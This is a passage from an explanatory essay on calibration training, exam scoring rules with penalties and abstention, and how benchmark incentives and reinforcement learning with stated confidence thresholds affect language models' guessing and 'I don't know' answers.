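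Subtracting 21 points achieves 89% of the improvement that exact relabelling does. It also improves the Brier score by almost exactly as much as recognising ten more failures, so an employer can tell the two changes apart by the AUC but not by the Brier score alone. A worker who has learned to recognise more failures can still relabel and reach a Brier score of 0.136, but one who has only relabelled can't improve further without learning something about the work.

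### Showing people their own calibration

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, put people through 11 sessions of 200 questions each. According to Stone and Opel, people received a calibration graph, several scores and a five-to-ten-minute discussion after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

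Discrimination did not improve. This fits the idea that people were mostly learning to relabel their confidence, since one graph of 200 answers is enough to show someone that they are right 85% of the time when they say "100%". Learning to notice their own mistakes would probably take longer.

Benson and Önkal asked people to forecast football games, 55 in each of four sessions, and gave them feedback before each of the last three. Calibration feedback improved calibration, again in a single step, but the improvement came between the second and third sessions. One round may not have been enough because a graph of 55 forecasts is much noisier than a graph of 200. Another group received feedback on its discrimination, which had hardly more effect than the very small effect of outcome feedback. Someone who learns that their discrimination is poor still doesn't know which games they misjudged.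 Performance feedback also made people switch to rounder probabilities, such as 70% instead of 72%.

Even short training can have some effect. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, an exploratory study by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. The harder of the app's training exercises took less than 30 minutes and modestly reduced overconfidence.

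### Teaching people about the task

Stone and Opel compared performance and environmental feedback on the same task. They showed slides of artworks to 84 students who had not studied art history and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as Renaissance rather than Medieval. The students judged 100 slides, received some training or none, and then judged 100 more. An earlier group had found half the slides in each set hard and the other half easy.

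People in one group saw their own calibration graphs and had a two-to-five-minute talk about them, which included advice to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. A second group attended a 30-minute lecture on how to recognise each period and kept their notes for the second test. The third group spent the time on an unrelated task. The table gives the results before and after training. Discrimination is the term from the Brier score, and higher discrimination is better.

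| Training | Slides | Overconfidence (points) | Share right | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | Hard | 18.8 → 10.6 | 56% → 58% | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Performance feedback | Easy | 4.2 → −2.2 | 73% → 75% | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Environmental feedback | Hard | 17.6 → 18.4 | 57% → 71% | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Environmental feedback | Easy | 4.1 → 11.2 | 74% → 81% | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| None | Hard | 18.8 → 16.8 | 58% → 60% | 0.055 → 0.056 |
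| None | Easy | 4.9 → 2.3 | 75% → 79% | 0.112 → 0.135 |

In Stone and Opel's study, performance feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't improve discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination but made students more overconfident on the easy slides. Stone and Opel conclude that calibration and discrimination are separate skills that need separate training.

The figures also suggest that neither group paid much attention to difficulty when adjusting its confidence. In the performance group, average confidence (the share of correct answers plus overconfidence) fell by about 6 points on the hard slides and 4 on the easy ones, although it needed a large cut only on the hard slides. In the lecture group, it rose by about 15 points on the hard slides, roughly matching the 14-point gain in accuracy, and by about 14 points on the easy ones, twice the 7-point gain in accuracy.

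Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture was too definite. It presented the features of each period as firm rules, so students may have expected to classify nearly everything correctly. In an experiment that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published in 1977, training reduced overconfidence instead. People studied samples of European and American handwriting and had to work out their own rules for telling them apart. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for people without this training. The samples may have given them a more realistic idea of how much they had learned, but the hard-easy effect also predicts less overconfidence, because the training made the task easier.

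The practical advice is to give both kinds of feedback, as the Good Judgment Project's training did, though Stone and Opel didn't test the combination.

### Telling people which answers were right

Outcome feedback did little for Benson and Önkal's forecasters, but in other experiments it has had larger effects, both reducing and increasing overconfidence. Stone and Opel describe a 1987 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues in which people first answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned how badly they had done were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who got no feedback were overconfident. In a 1997 study by Lazar Stankov and John Crawford, outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident.

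Stone and Opel argue that outcomes affect overconfidence to the extent that they show people how well they are doing. Five surprising failures are easy to remember, but with a long list of mixed results, people have to count for themselves how often they were right at each level of confidence, and their count may be too high.

*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports the largest experiments on this question. Haddara and Rahnev tested 518 people on visual judgements, telling about half of them after every trial whether they were right and never telling the rest. Even after seven days of training, feedback had not made people better at the task or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But it reduced their bias towards one response over the other and improved their calibration. So outcome feedback can work like performance feedback, at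 least when people repeat one simple task so often that their success rate becomes obvious.

Giving people their outcomes as well as a summary isn't necessarily better than giving them only the summary. *Impact of Feedback on Accuracy of Confidence Levels Assigned by Interpreters* (Thomas and Sadacca, 1967) reports an experiment with 60 US Army trainees learning to identify military targets in aerial photographs. The trainees examined a set of photographs on each of three days and gave their confidence in every identification. On the second and third days, three of the four groups first received feedback on the previous day's work. The table gives each group's average score for the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, where lower is better.

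| Feedback | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of own confidence and accuracy | 39.1 | 32.0 | 38.9 |
| Summary, plus marked answers and the photographs | 39.7 | 39.9 | 43.7 |
| Summary, plus figures said to come from earlier classes | 39.3 | 29.8 | 35.3 |
| None | 39.5 | 43.2 | 49.4 |

Trainees who could go back over their marked answers did worse than those who saw only the summary. Thomas and Sadacca think the marked answers may have distracted trainees from the summary. Each group had only 15 people, so the exact ranking is uncertain. None of the feedback improved the identifications themselves.

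### Whether people can learn to monitor themselves

The experiments so far suggest that feedback on confidence improves calibration but not discrimination. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) reported an exception in *Domain-general enhancements of metacognitive ability through adaptive training*. They trained 61 people on a visual task over eight sessions and tested them before and after. During training, 29 people received feedback on how well their confidence ratings matched their accuracy, and the other 32 received feedback only on their visual decisions.

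The experimental group's Brier scores improved more than the control group's, and the improvement carried over to new images and to a memory task that nobody had trained on. The group's metacognitive efficiency (discrimination adjusted for task performance) also rose. If the result holds, people can learn a general skill of monitoring their own thinking and apply it to new kinds of work.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalysed the data and found that the gain appeared abruptly between the first test and the first training session. After that, the two groups did not differ significantly in how their efficiency changed. The researchers identified two other things that had changed at the same time as the gain appeared.

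The first test and the training differed in two ways. The experimental group earned bonuses for good confidence ratings during the training but not during the first test. The meaning of the rating scale, which ran from 1 (very low confidence) to 4 (very high confidence), also changed. In the first test, people would naturally have used 1 for a guess, which has a 50% chance of being right on this task. Under the training's bonuses and instructions, 1 meant certainty of being wrong, so a guess fell between 2 and 3. People rarely feel sure that they have just made a mistake on such a task, so they had reason to use mainly 3 and 4. Their average confidence did jump between the last five trials of the first test and the first five of the training. Rouy and colleagues argue that using fewer levels can raise the efficiency measure without any improvement in self-knowledge.

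They then repeated the experiment with bonuses in all ten sessions and a consistent scale. Efficiency did not improve relative to the original control group. The data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one (Bayes factor 0.17), which is conventionally considered moderate evidence.

The replication also has weaknesses. Only 18 people remained after dropouts and exclusions, they had no control group of their own, and they received feedback from the first session on. If people learn most of what they can from the first feedback, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found, some of the gain could already have been present in the session that Rouy and colleagues used as their baseline. The replication is therefore better evidence against slow improvement over many sessions than against quick improvement. It also concerns efficiency, so Carpenter and colleagues' improvement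 in Brier scores may still reflect better calibration. But Haddara and Rahnev also found no gain in discrimination, with a far larger sample, and the case that feedback can train discrimination remains weak.

Research on students can't settle the dispute. *Meta-analysis of Interventions for Monitoring Accuracy in Problem Solving* (Janssen and Lazonder, 2024) combined 35 studies of ways to help students judge their own work more accurately on problems in subjects such as mathematics and science. The average effect was 0.25 standard deviations (95% interval 0.12 to 0.37), so the average student who received help judged their work better than about 60% of those who didn't. The effect was 0.65 in laboratories but only 0.16 in classrooms. Giving students an external standard, such as the correct answers or feedback on their earlier judgements, had an effect of 0.28, but its interval ran from 0.01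 to 0.54.

All of these studies measured the gap between students' judgements and their results. That gap can shrink because students get better at recognising which problems they got wrong, or because they lower all their estimates.

### A commercial course for intelligence analysts

Companies now sell calibration training to organisations that depend on expert judgement. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a course from Hubbard Decision Research on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. It takes three to four hours online and includes 200 practice questions, with both outcome and performance feedback. It also teaches two techniques:

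- In the equivalent bet test, an analyst who is 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000. She can bet on her answer, or spin a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If she prefers to bet on her answer, she should raise her confidence, and if she prefers the wheel, she should lower it. She repeats this until she has no preference.
- In a premortem, she assumes that her answer is wrong, explains how that could have happened, and adjusts her confidence. This resembles writing down a reason against an answer, which helped people in Koriat and colleagues' experiments.

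About a week before the course, and usually within a few days after it, the analysts answered 40 questions about the populations of large cities. For 20, they judged a statement true or false and rated their confidence. For the other 20, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer.

Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges and underconfident on the true-false questions. Afterward, they were much better calibrated on the ranges but even more underconfident on the true-false questions. Averaged over the two formats, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, which makes the course look almost perfectly effective only because the two errors partly cancelled.

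Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made analysts less confident. Its materials were mostly about overconfidence and included a statement that participants would probably be overconfident at first. Lowering analysts' confidence could be harmful in their real work, which often resembles the true-false questions. Kelly and Mandel cite an earlier study of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts that found underconfidence.

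Their other argument is less convincing. Analysts who improved most on one format did not tend to improve most on the other, which Kelly and Mandel take as a sign that the course hadn't strengthened a general ability to monitor confidence. But if the course had lowered everyone's confidence by different amounts, the changes in the two formats should have been correlated too. With 20 questions per format, each person's score may have been too noisy to show a correlation. Or analysts may have learned a separate rule for each format. The course told them to start with extremely wide ranges, which would correct narrow ranges without making anyone less sure of a true-false answer. Kelly and Mandel also didn't measure discrimination, so their results don't show whether the analysts became better or worse at knowing which answers to trust.

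### How far the training carries over

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training transferred modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. In *Enhancing Calibration* (1986), Glenberg, Sanocki and Epstein found a similar limit when people judged how well they had understood a text. Feedback on a practice test improved their calibration only if the final test required closely related knowledge and thinking.

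The benefit seems to last. Three months to a year after their training, 15 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants took the same 500-question test as the untrained people and the overconfidence researchers described earlier. Their calibration error was 0.0055, less than half the untrained group's 0.0118. They said they were certain of 10% of their answers and were right on 96% of those, while the untrained people said they were certain of 22% and were right on 85% of those.

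But the trained group was no better at adjusting its confidence to difficulty. On the measure of this described earlier, where 1 is ideal, it scored 0.30 and the untrained group scored 0.37. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that trained people would show no overconfidence on a test where they got 63% right, compared with 78% for untrained people. The trained group got 67% right both in its last round of training and on this test. As Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledge, its good calibration may have been luck in the choice of questions. The training seems to have taught people how confident to be on questions of a certain difficulty, so on an easier test they might have been worse calibrated than untrained people.

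Lichtenstein later doubted whether such training was worthwhile. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) argues that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard those events as independent. Suppose an engineer submits 50 patches that all depend on one assumption, which she rightly thinks has an 80% chance of being true. She rates every patch 80%. Either all 50 work or all 50 fail, so she looks badly calibrated either way, although her ratings were reasonable. If she had learned the first result before rating the second patch, she would have changed the other 49 ratings. Trainers should therefore use questions that don't share a hidden assumption, or they may try to correct errors that people haven't made.

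### Exposing a mere downward shift

A trainer who wants to know whether a course did more than lower everyone's confidence needs a control group, some easy questions, a second task format and a measure of discrimination.

Comparing trainees with a control group, which takes the same tests without the training, can show a benefit that the trainees' scores alone would hide. In Thomas and Sadacca's study, trainees who saw only the summary scored about the same on the third day (38.9) as on the first (39.1), but the third day's photographs were harder, and the group without feedback got worse by 10 points. The comparison can also cast doubt on an apparent benefit. Discrimination on Stone and Opel's easy slides rose significantly after the lecture, but it also rose among students who had received no training, and the two gains did not differ significantly. Kelly and Mandel had no control group,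 so practice at answering questions about city populations might account for some of the change they found.

A control group alone, though, can't show whether participants' judgement improved or their confidence fell across the board, because either would reduce overconfidence on hard questions. Testing participants on easy questions can separate the two. Suppose the worker who subtracts 21 points from every rating moves to easier work. Submissions they would once have rated 0.9 are now right 95% of the time, and those they would have rated 0.6 are right 80% of the time. Without the subtraction, the worker would be underconfident by 11 points, and with it they are underconfident by 32. A worker with better judgement would have raised their ratings. The trainer should choose the easy questions in advance, using something other than the participants' own answers to measure difficulty, to avoid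 the artefact that exaggerated the early evidence for the hard-easy effect.

The second format should be one in which people tend to make the opposite error. The course would have looked like a clear success if Kelly and Mandel had asked only for ranges, and harmful if they had asked only true-false questions. They admit they found this out by luck, since they had expected overconfidence on both. A developer could ask a coding agent for the probability that its patch works and for a range for the number of tests the patch will fail.

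The trainer can measure discrimination by comparing AUC before and after the course, and by checking whether confidence fell more on wrong answers than on right ones, as Kaddour and colleagues did for coding agents after a bug search.

A course that only shifts people's confidence may still be worth having. Someone who decides alone whether to look something up has nobody to adjust her confidence ratings, so she benefits if she is right 90% of the time when she feels 90% sure. But a manager who receives people's ratings and records the outcomes can adjust the ratings himself and use the training time to teach people about the work.

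## Penalising wrong answers and allowing "I don't know"

On most exams and AI benchmarks, test-takers give an answer without a probability, so when they are unsure they can only guess or abstain, by leaving a blank or saying "I don't know". A coding agent can also abstain by admitting that it hasn't finished the task. Whether abstaining makes sense depends on how the examiner scores a blank compared with a wrong answer.

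### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. Someone whose chance of being right is p can expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering. That is more than 0 when

p > L / (1 + L).

An examiner who wants people to answer only when their chance p of being right is above a threshold t can set the penalty for a wrong answer at L = t / (1 − t). The expected score for answering is then (p − t) / (1 − t), which is positive only when p is above t.

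For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. Someone who is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while someone who is 70% sure expects −0.2 and should abstain. A threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero and even a wild guess is worth making.

### A penalty too small to discourage guessing

For decades the SAT, an American university admissions test, used formula scoring, which took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. A blind guess among five options has exactly that chance, so it gains nothing on average. But anyone who can rule out even one option does better on average by guessing than by leaving the question blank.

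| Options left | Chance of guessing right | Average gain from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.38 |

Students who leave such questions blank give up points they could expect to gain with little risk by guessing. A student who has narrowed 20 questions down to two options each would gain 7.5 points on average by guessing on all of them, with about a 1 in 800 chance of losing points overall.

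Exams with formula scoring usually came with instructions that discouraged guessing. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) criticised this combination in *To Guess or Not to Guess*. They showed that answering always gives at least as high an expected score as leaving a blank, so a student who trusts the instructions does worse than one who ignores them. Budescu and Bar-Hillel preferred counting only right answers, because every student then has the same obvious best strategy. The College Board dropped the SAT's penalty for wrong answers in 2016.

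### Equal knowledge, unequal scores

A penalty also makes the score depend on a student's attitude to risk. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Katherine Baldiga gave people practice questions from SAT history tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty. With a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew as much and were equally confident. Differences in willingness to take risks explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions got significantly lower scores.

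Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam. In *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, Coffman and Klinowski (2020) found that the reform reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among the strongest candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

Rewarding blanks has a similar effect to penalising errors. *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2021) analysed about 10,000 mathematics tests that gave marks for a blank on half the questions and none on the rest. Girls left more blanks than boys even without the reward, by 0.17 standard deviations, and the reward widened the gap by another 0.14. It lowered girls' scores by only 0.05 standard deviations, but that was enough to move them down about ten places in the ranking.

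Women don't always skip more questions than men, and they don't always fall behind when they do. Funk and Perrone (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which questions carried a penalty in an economics exam taken by more than 500 students at a Spanish university. Women did better than men on questions with and without a penalty, and their lead was larger on those with one. On the Turkish university admissions test, *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* found that among students on the quantitative track, women skipped more questions than men in mathematics but fewer in literature.

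Baldiga's result is the important one for a calibration programme, because if two people are equally sure of an answer and only one gives it, silence isn't a reliable measure of confidence. Koriat and Goldsmith (1998) ask whether exam scores should depend on how well people can tell what they know. Perhaps scores shouldn't depend on this in a history exam, but doctors and coding agents need that ability to do their jobs.

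### Giving credit for partial knowledge

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed in 1965 that students should give a probability to every option. The examiner scores these with a proper scoring rule, under which students expect to score best on average by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. One such rule starts from 1 point and subtracts the squared error on each option. A student who knows nothing about a five-option question and gives each option 20% scores 0.2. One who has correctly narrowed it down to two options and gives each 50% scores 0.5, whichever of the two is right. Under formula scoring, the second student would have to guess between the two to get any credit for what she knows.

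Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, describes exams of this kind in university decision analysis courses. Other schemes approximate the idea without asking for probabilities. In elimination testing, students cross out the options they think are wrong. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* found that this cut the proportion of students who left any question blank by an average of 28% compared with ordinary penalties. PsyPost's *Updating the multiple choice test reveals a hidden cognitive advantage in women* describes a reasoning test in which women outperformed men when people could spread tokens over the options according to their confidence.

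The physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin of University College London developed a simpler scheme, certainty-based marking, in which students choose one answer and one of three levels of certainty. *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide to the version in the online course software Moodle, lists the marks. The table's last three columns show the average mark a student can expect at each level for three chances of being right.

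| Certainty | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Best when chance of being right is | Expected at 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 1 | 0 | below 67% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 (middle) | 2 | −2 | 67–80% | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 (high) | 3 | −6 | above 80% | −1.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The thresholds are the points where neighbouring levels give the same expected mark. Level 1 gives p and level 2 gives 2p − 2(1 − p), which are equal at p = 2/3. Level 3 gives 3p − 6(1 − p), which equals the level 2 mark at p = 0.8. Level 1 has no penalty, so nobody gains by leaving a blank. Cautious students therefore have no reason to lose marks by skipping questions, though they can still lose marks by choosing level 1 too often.

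After a test, students get performance feedback showing what percentage they got right at each level. They can also earn a bonus for discrimination. Suppose a student gets 80% right and averages 1.5 marks per question. Another student who got 80% right but chose level 3 every time would average 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The first student's average is 0.3 marks higher, which Moodle converts into a bonus of 3 percentage points.

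The classroom results are better evidence that certainty ratings improve exams than that they improve students' calibration. Gardner-Medwin chose the bonus size that made the total score best predict results on related tests, so the ratings evidently contain useful information beyond the number of right answers. Moodle reports that bonuses are more consistently positive in exams than in practice tests, but students have also studied more by the time of the exam, so the marking scheme may not be the reason.

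### What people gain by staying silent

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, studied how people perform when they may withhold answers. They gave 71 Israeli students 60 general-knowledge questions, either open-ended or with five options. The students first had to answer every question and rate their confidence, then retook the test with permission to skip questions. A right answer earned one shekel, and a wrong one cost either one shekel or ten.

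| Format | Condition | Share of given answers that were right | Share of all questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Had to answer | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Open-ended | Could skip, penalty 1 | 76.4% | 38.0% |
| Open-ended | Could skip, penalty 10 | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| Five options | Had to answer | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Five options | Could skip, penalty 1 | 84.4% | 47.3% |
| Five options | Could skip, penalty 10 | 91.1% | 43.6% |

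Accuracy rose sharply when students could skip questions, but they also withheld some correct answers. On the open-ended questions, the larger penalty seems to have improved accuracy without further reducing the number of correct answers, but the students who faced it had also done better when they had to answer every question. After adjusting for this difference, Koriat and Goldsmith found that across both formats the larger penalty raised accuracy from 81% to 89% and reduced the share of questions answered correctly from 45% to 39%.

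The students raised their confidence thresholds for answering when the penalty was larger, but not by enough. The best threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.91 for a penalty of 10. Judging by which answers they chose to give, the students used thresholds of about 0.61 and 0.84. The method can overestimate a threshold, so the first figure may be too high, but overestimation can't explain why the second is below 0.91. The researchers had promised that nobody would have to pay for a net loss, which may have weakened the larger penalty's effect.

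The higher the threshold, the more correct answers a person withholds. In one of Koriat and Goldsmith's simulations, a perfectly calibrated person spreads her answers evenly over 11 levels of confidence, from 0% to 100%. If she answers everything, half her answers are right. With a threshold of 50%, 75% of the answers she gives are right, and she answers 41% of all the questions correctly. With a threshold of 90%, those figures are 95% and 17%.

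All of this depends on discrimination. If confidence is unrelated to being right, withholding less confident answers removes right and wrong ones in equal proportion, so a person answers fewer questions without becoming more accurate. To test people with poor discrimination, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 more students a test that included deceptive questions, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. On these questions the students averaged 32% confidence but were right only 12% of the time, and their confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. They still used it to decide what to answer, since they had no better guide and no sign that it was unreliable here. Their confidence averaged 67% on the deceptive questions they chose to answer, compared with 15% on those they skipped.

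### AI benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models are always like students taking an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers. They asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains made-up facts. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores, so they favour models that guess.

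They propose adding a sentence to each question in existing benchmarks that tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident and gives the penalty for a wrong answer, t / (1 − t). (The paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 instead of 3.) They think another specialised benchmark for made-up answers would do little good while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

They want the prompt to state the penalty for wrong answers because the best behaviour depends on it. If the penalty is hidden, models that often say "I don't know" score better when it is large, and models that answer most questions score better when it is small. If the prompt states it, a single model can do well whatever the penalty is by adjusting how often it answers.

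*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested the proposal on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered either normally or with a safeguard that made it answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The table gives average scores per question.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated: normal → safeguard | Penalty 1, rule not stated: normal → safeguard | Penalty 1, rule stated: normal → safeguard |
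|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's score when wrong answers carried no penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, it raised every score even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to reward caution. Stating the penalty in the prompt had a separate benefit, clearest in the normal condition, where Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

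The models did not adjust enough, though. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. Like the students who faced the ten-shekel penalty, they kept answering when they weren't sure enough.

### Objections to stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely give a threshold. Someone who asks about a lift's weight limit expects the assistant to realise that a wrong answer could be dangerous. A test that states the penalty can't measure whether a model would recognise the danger without being told. The scheme also divides all responses into right, wrong and "I don't know", so it has no category for useful hedges such as "sometime in autumn".

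A penalised score is also harder to interpret. A model with a low score may know little, or it may know a lot and guess too often. Penalties cause the same problem in exams. Researchers who want to measure how much a model knows have a good reason to make it answer every question. They could report results with and without a penalty, as the 2026 experiment does.

It's also unclear how much of models' guessing comes from the benchmarks. The argument shows that developers have an incentive to produce models that guess, but not how strongly they respond to it. OpenAI's own models suggest that the incentive isn't decisive. On the same factual questions, its o4-mini gave slightly more correct answers than its later GPT-5-mini, but only because it answered nearly every question, and it got more than three quarters of them wrong. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, which abstained far more often.

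The leading models of late 2026 also differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

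A low rate doesn't by itself make a model the better choice, since a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 59% of the rest incorrectly, while another answers 400 correctly and 11% of the rest incorrectly. The first gives 236 wrong answers and the second 66. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, the first model scores 364 and the second 334. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the first scores −108 and the second 202, so the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

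### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

Developers can also use the penalty as a reward in reinforcement learning. With a fixed penalty, the model learns a single threshold, so a user who needs a different threshold needs a different model. In 2025 Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this by varying the threshold during training and stating it in each prompt, but their model made about as many errors whatever threshold the prompt gave.

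*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a routine step in the training method. The model produces a group of responses to each question, eight in the paper's experiments. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

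Suppose four of the eight responses are wrong and four are abstentions. With a threshold of 0.5, the wrong answers get −1 and the abstentions get 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the method rescales the rewards to −1 for wrong answers and +1 for abstentions. With a threshold of 0.9, the wrong answers get −9. The average is then −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the rescaled rewards are again −1 and +1. The model gets the same correction even though the penalty is nine times as large. The size of the penalty can affect training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

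He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation, but the largest penalties then dominated training and made it unstable. They fixed this by gradually shrinking all the rewards for high thresholds during training. By the end, a right answer scored 1 − t and a wrong one scored −t. Multiplying every reward at a given threshold by the same positive number doesn't change when the model should answer.

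This time the model did respond to the threshold. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a small Qwen model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 68% to 81%. When made to answer every question, it was nearly as accurate as a model trained in the ordinary way. On competition mathematics, a larger model's abstention rate rose fairly smoothly as the threshold increased in steps of one percentage point, and the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones.

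The small model's 81% was below the highest threshold, 90%, and the shortfall was concentrated in a few subjects. The larger model met every threshold on school mathematics. But on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts on which it was right only 8% of the time when it had to answer, its accuracy averaged 37 points below the threshold. As with people answering deceptive questions, a threshold helps only if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Both models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers trained each version only once.

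### Choosing a penalty without silencing the worker

A high threshold can also make a worker abstain from everything. Suppose a coding agent solves 35% of its tasks and can't tell which ones. With a threshold of 0.75, it expects 0.35 − 0.65 × 3 = −1.6 points per submission, so it does best by never submitting anything. That may suit an employer who can't check patches, but one who can would lose the 35% that work. Constant abstention can also stop the agent from learning, because if all eight responses to a question are abstentions, they get the same reward and there is no difference for training to reinforce.

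The rule so far assumes that abstaining costs nothing, but if an agent declines a task, someone else usually has to do it. Suppose that costs c points. Answering then pays when

p > (L − c) / (1 + L).

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3, adding a penalty of 1 for abstaining lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 0.75 to 0.5. The developer should estimate both penalties from the work itself, state them in the prompt, and report how many tasks the agent attempted and how many of those it got right. Running the same tasks at several stated thresholds will show whether the agent adjusts. Including a threshold of zero, with an instruction to make its best guess, will show how much it can do when it isn't allowed to abstain.

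Even an agent that follows its threshold perfectly reveals only which side of it each task falls on. A patch that it thinks is 76% likely to work looks the same as one it thinks is 99% likely to work. Asking for a probability avoids this, and He and colleagues prove that the two approaches are closely related. Suppose a worker states a probability, and an examiner uses it to decide whether the worker would have answered at every possible threshold from 0 to 1. At each threshold, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one costs t and an abstention earns nothing. The average over all thresholds is

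½ × (correctness − Brier penalty),

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Scoring one stated probability this way is therefore like setting the worker every possible penalty at once.

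## Accounting for the audience that hears the confidence

A proper scoring rule gives people who care only about their score a reason to report their confidence honestly. Most workers also care how their listeners react, because a client may buy the advice or a manager may promote the adviser. If listeners reward confidence, someone who has just finished a calibration course has a reason to overstate theirs again.

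Suppose an analyst's pay depends on her Brier score, but colleagues also respect her more the surer she sounds. Let p be her real belief and q the probability she reports. Let b be what the extra respect for reporting 100% instead of 0% is worth to her, in the same units as the score. She does best by minimising

(q − p)² + p(1 − p) − bq,

which is smallest at q = p + b/2. If b is 0.4, she adds 20 points to every report. A manager with her track record could subtract them again, except at the top of the scale, where she reports beliefs of 80%, 90% and 100% all as 100%. Relabelling can't recover those differences.

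### Status and sales

In 2012 Cameron Anderson and colleagues published six studies linking overconfidence to social status. In one, more than 200 business students read a list of names and events, some of them invented, and said which they recognised. Those who claimed to recognise more of the invented ones had higher status in their groups at the end of term. Others found that overconfident people behave in ways that make them look competent, and that people become more overconfident when they want status more. The studies were mainly about overplacement, the belief that one is better than others, so they don't directly show that inflating a probability wins respect.

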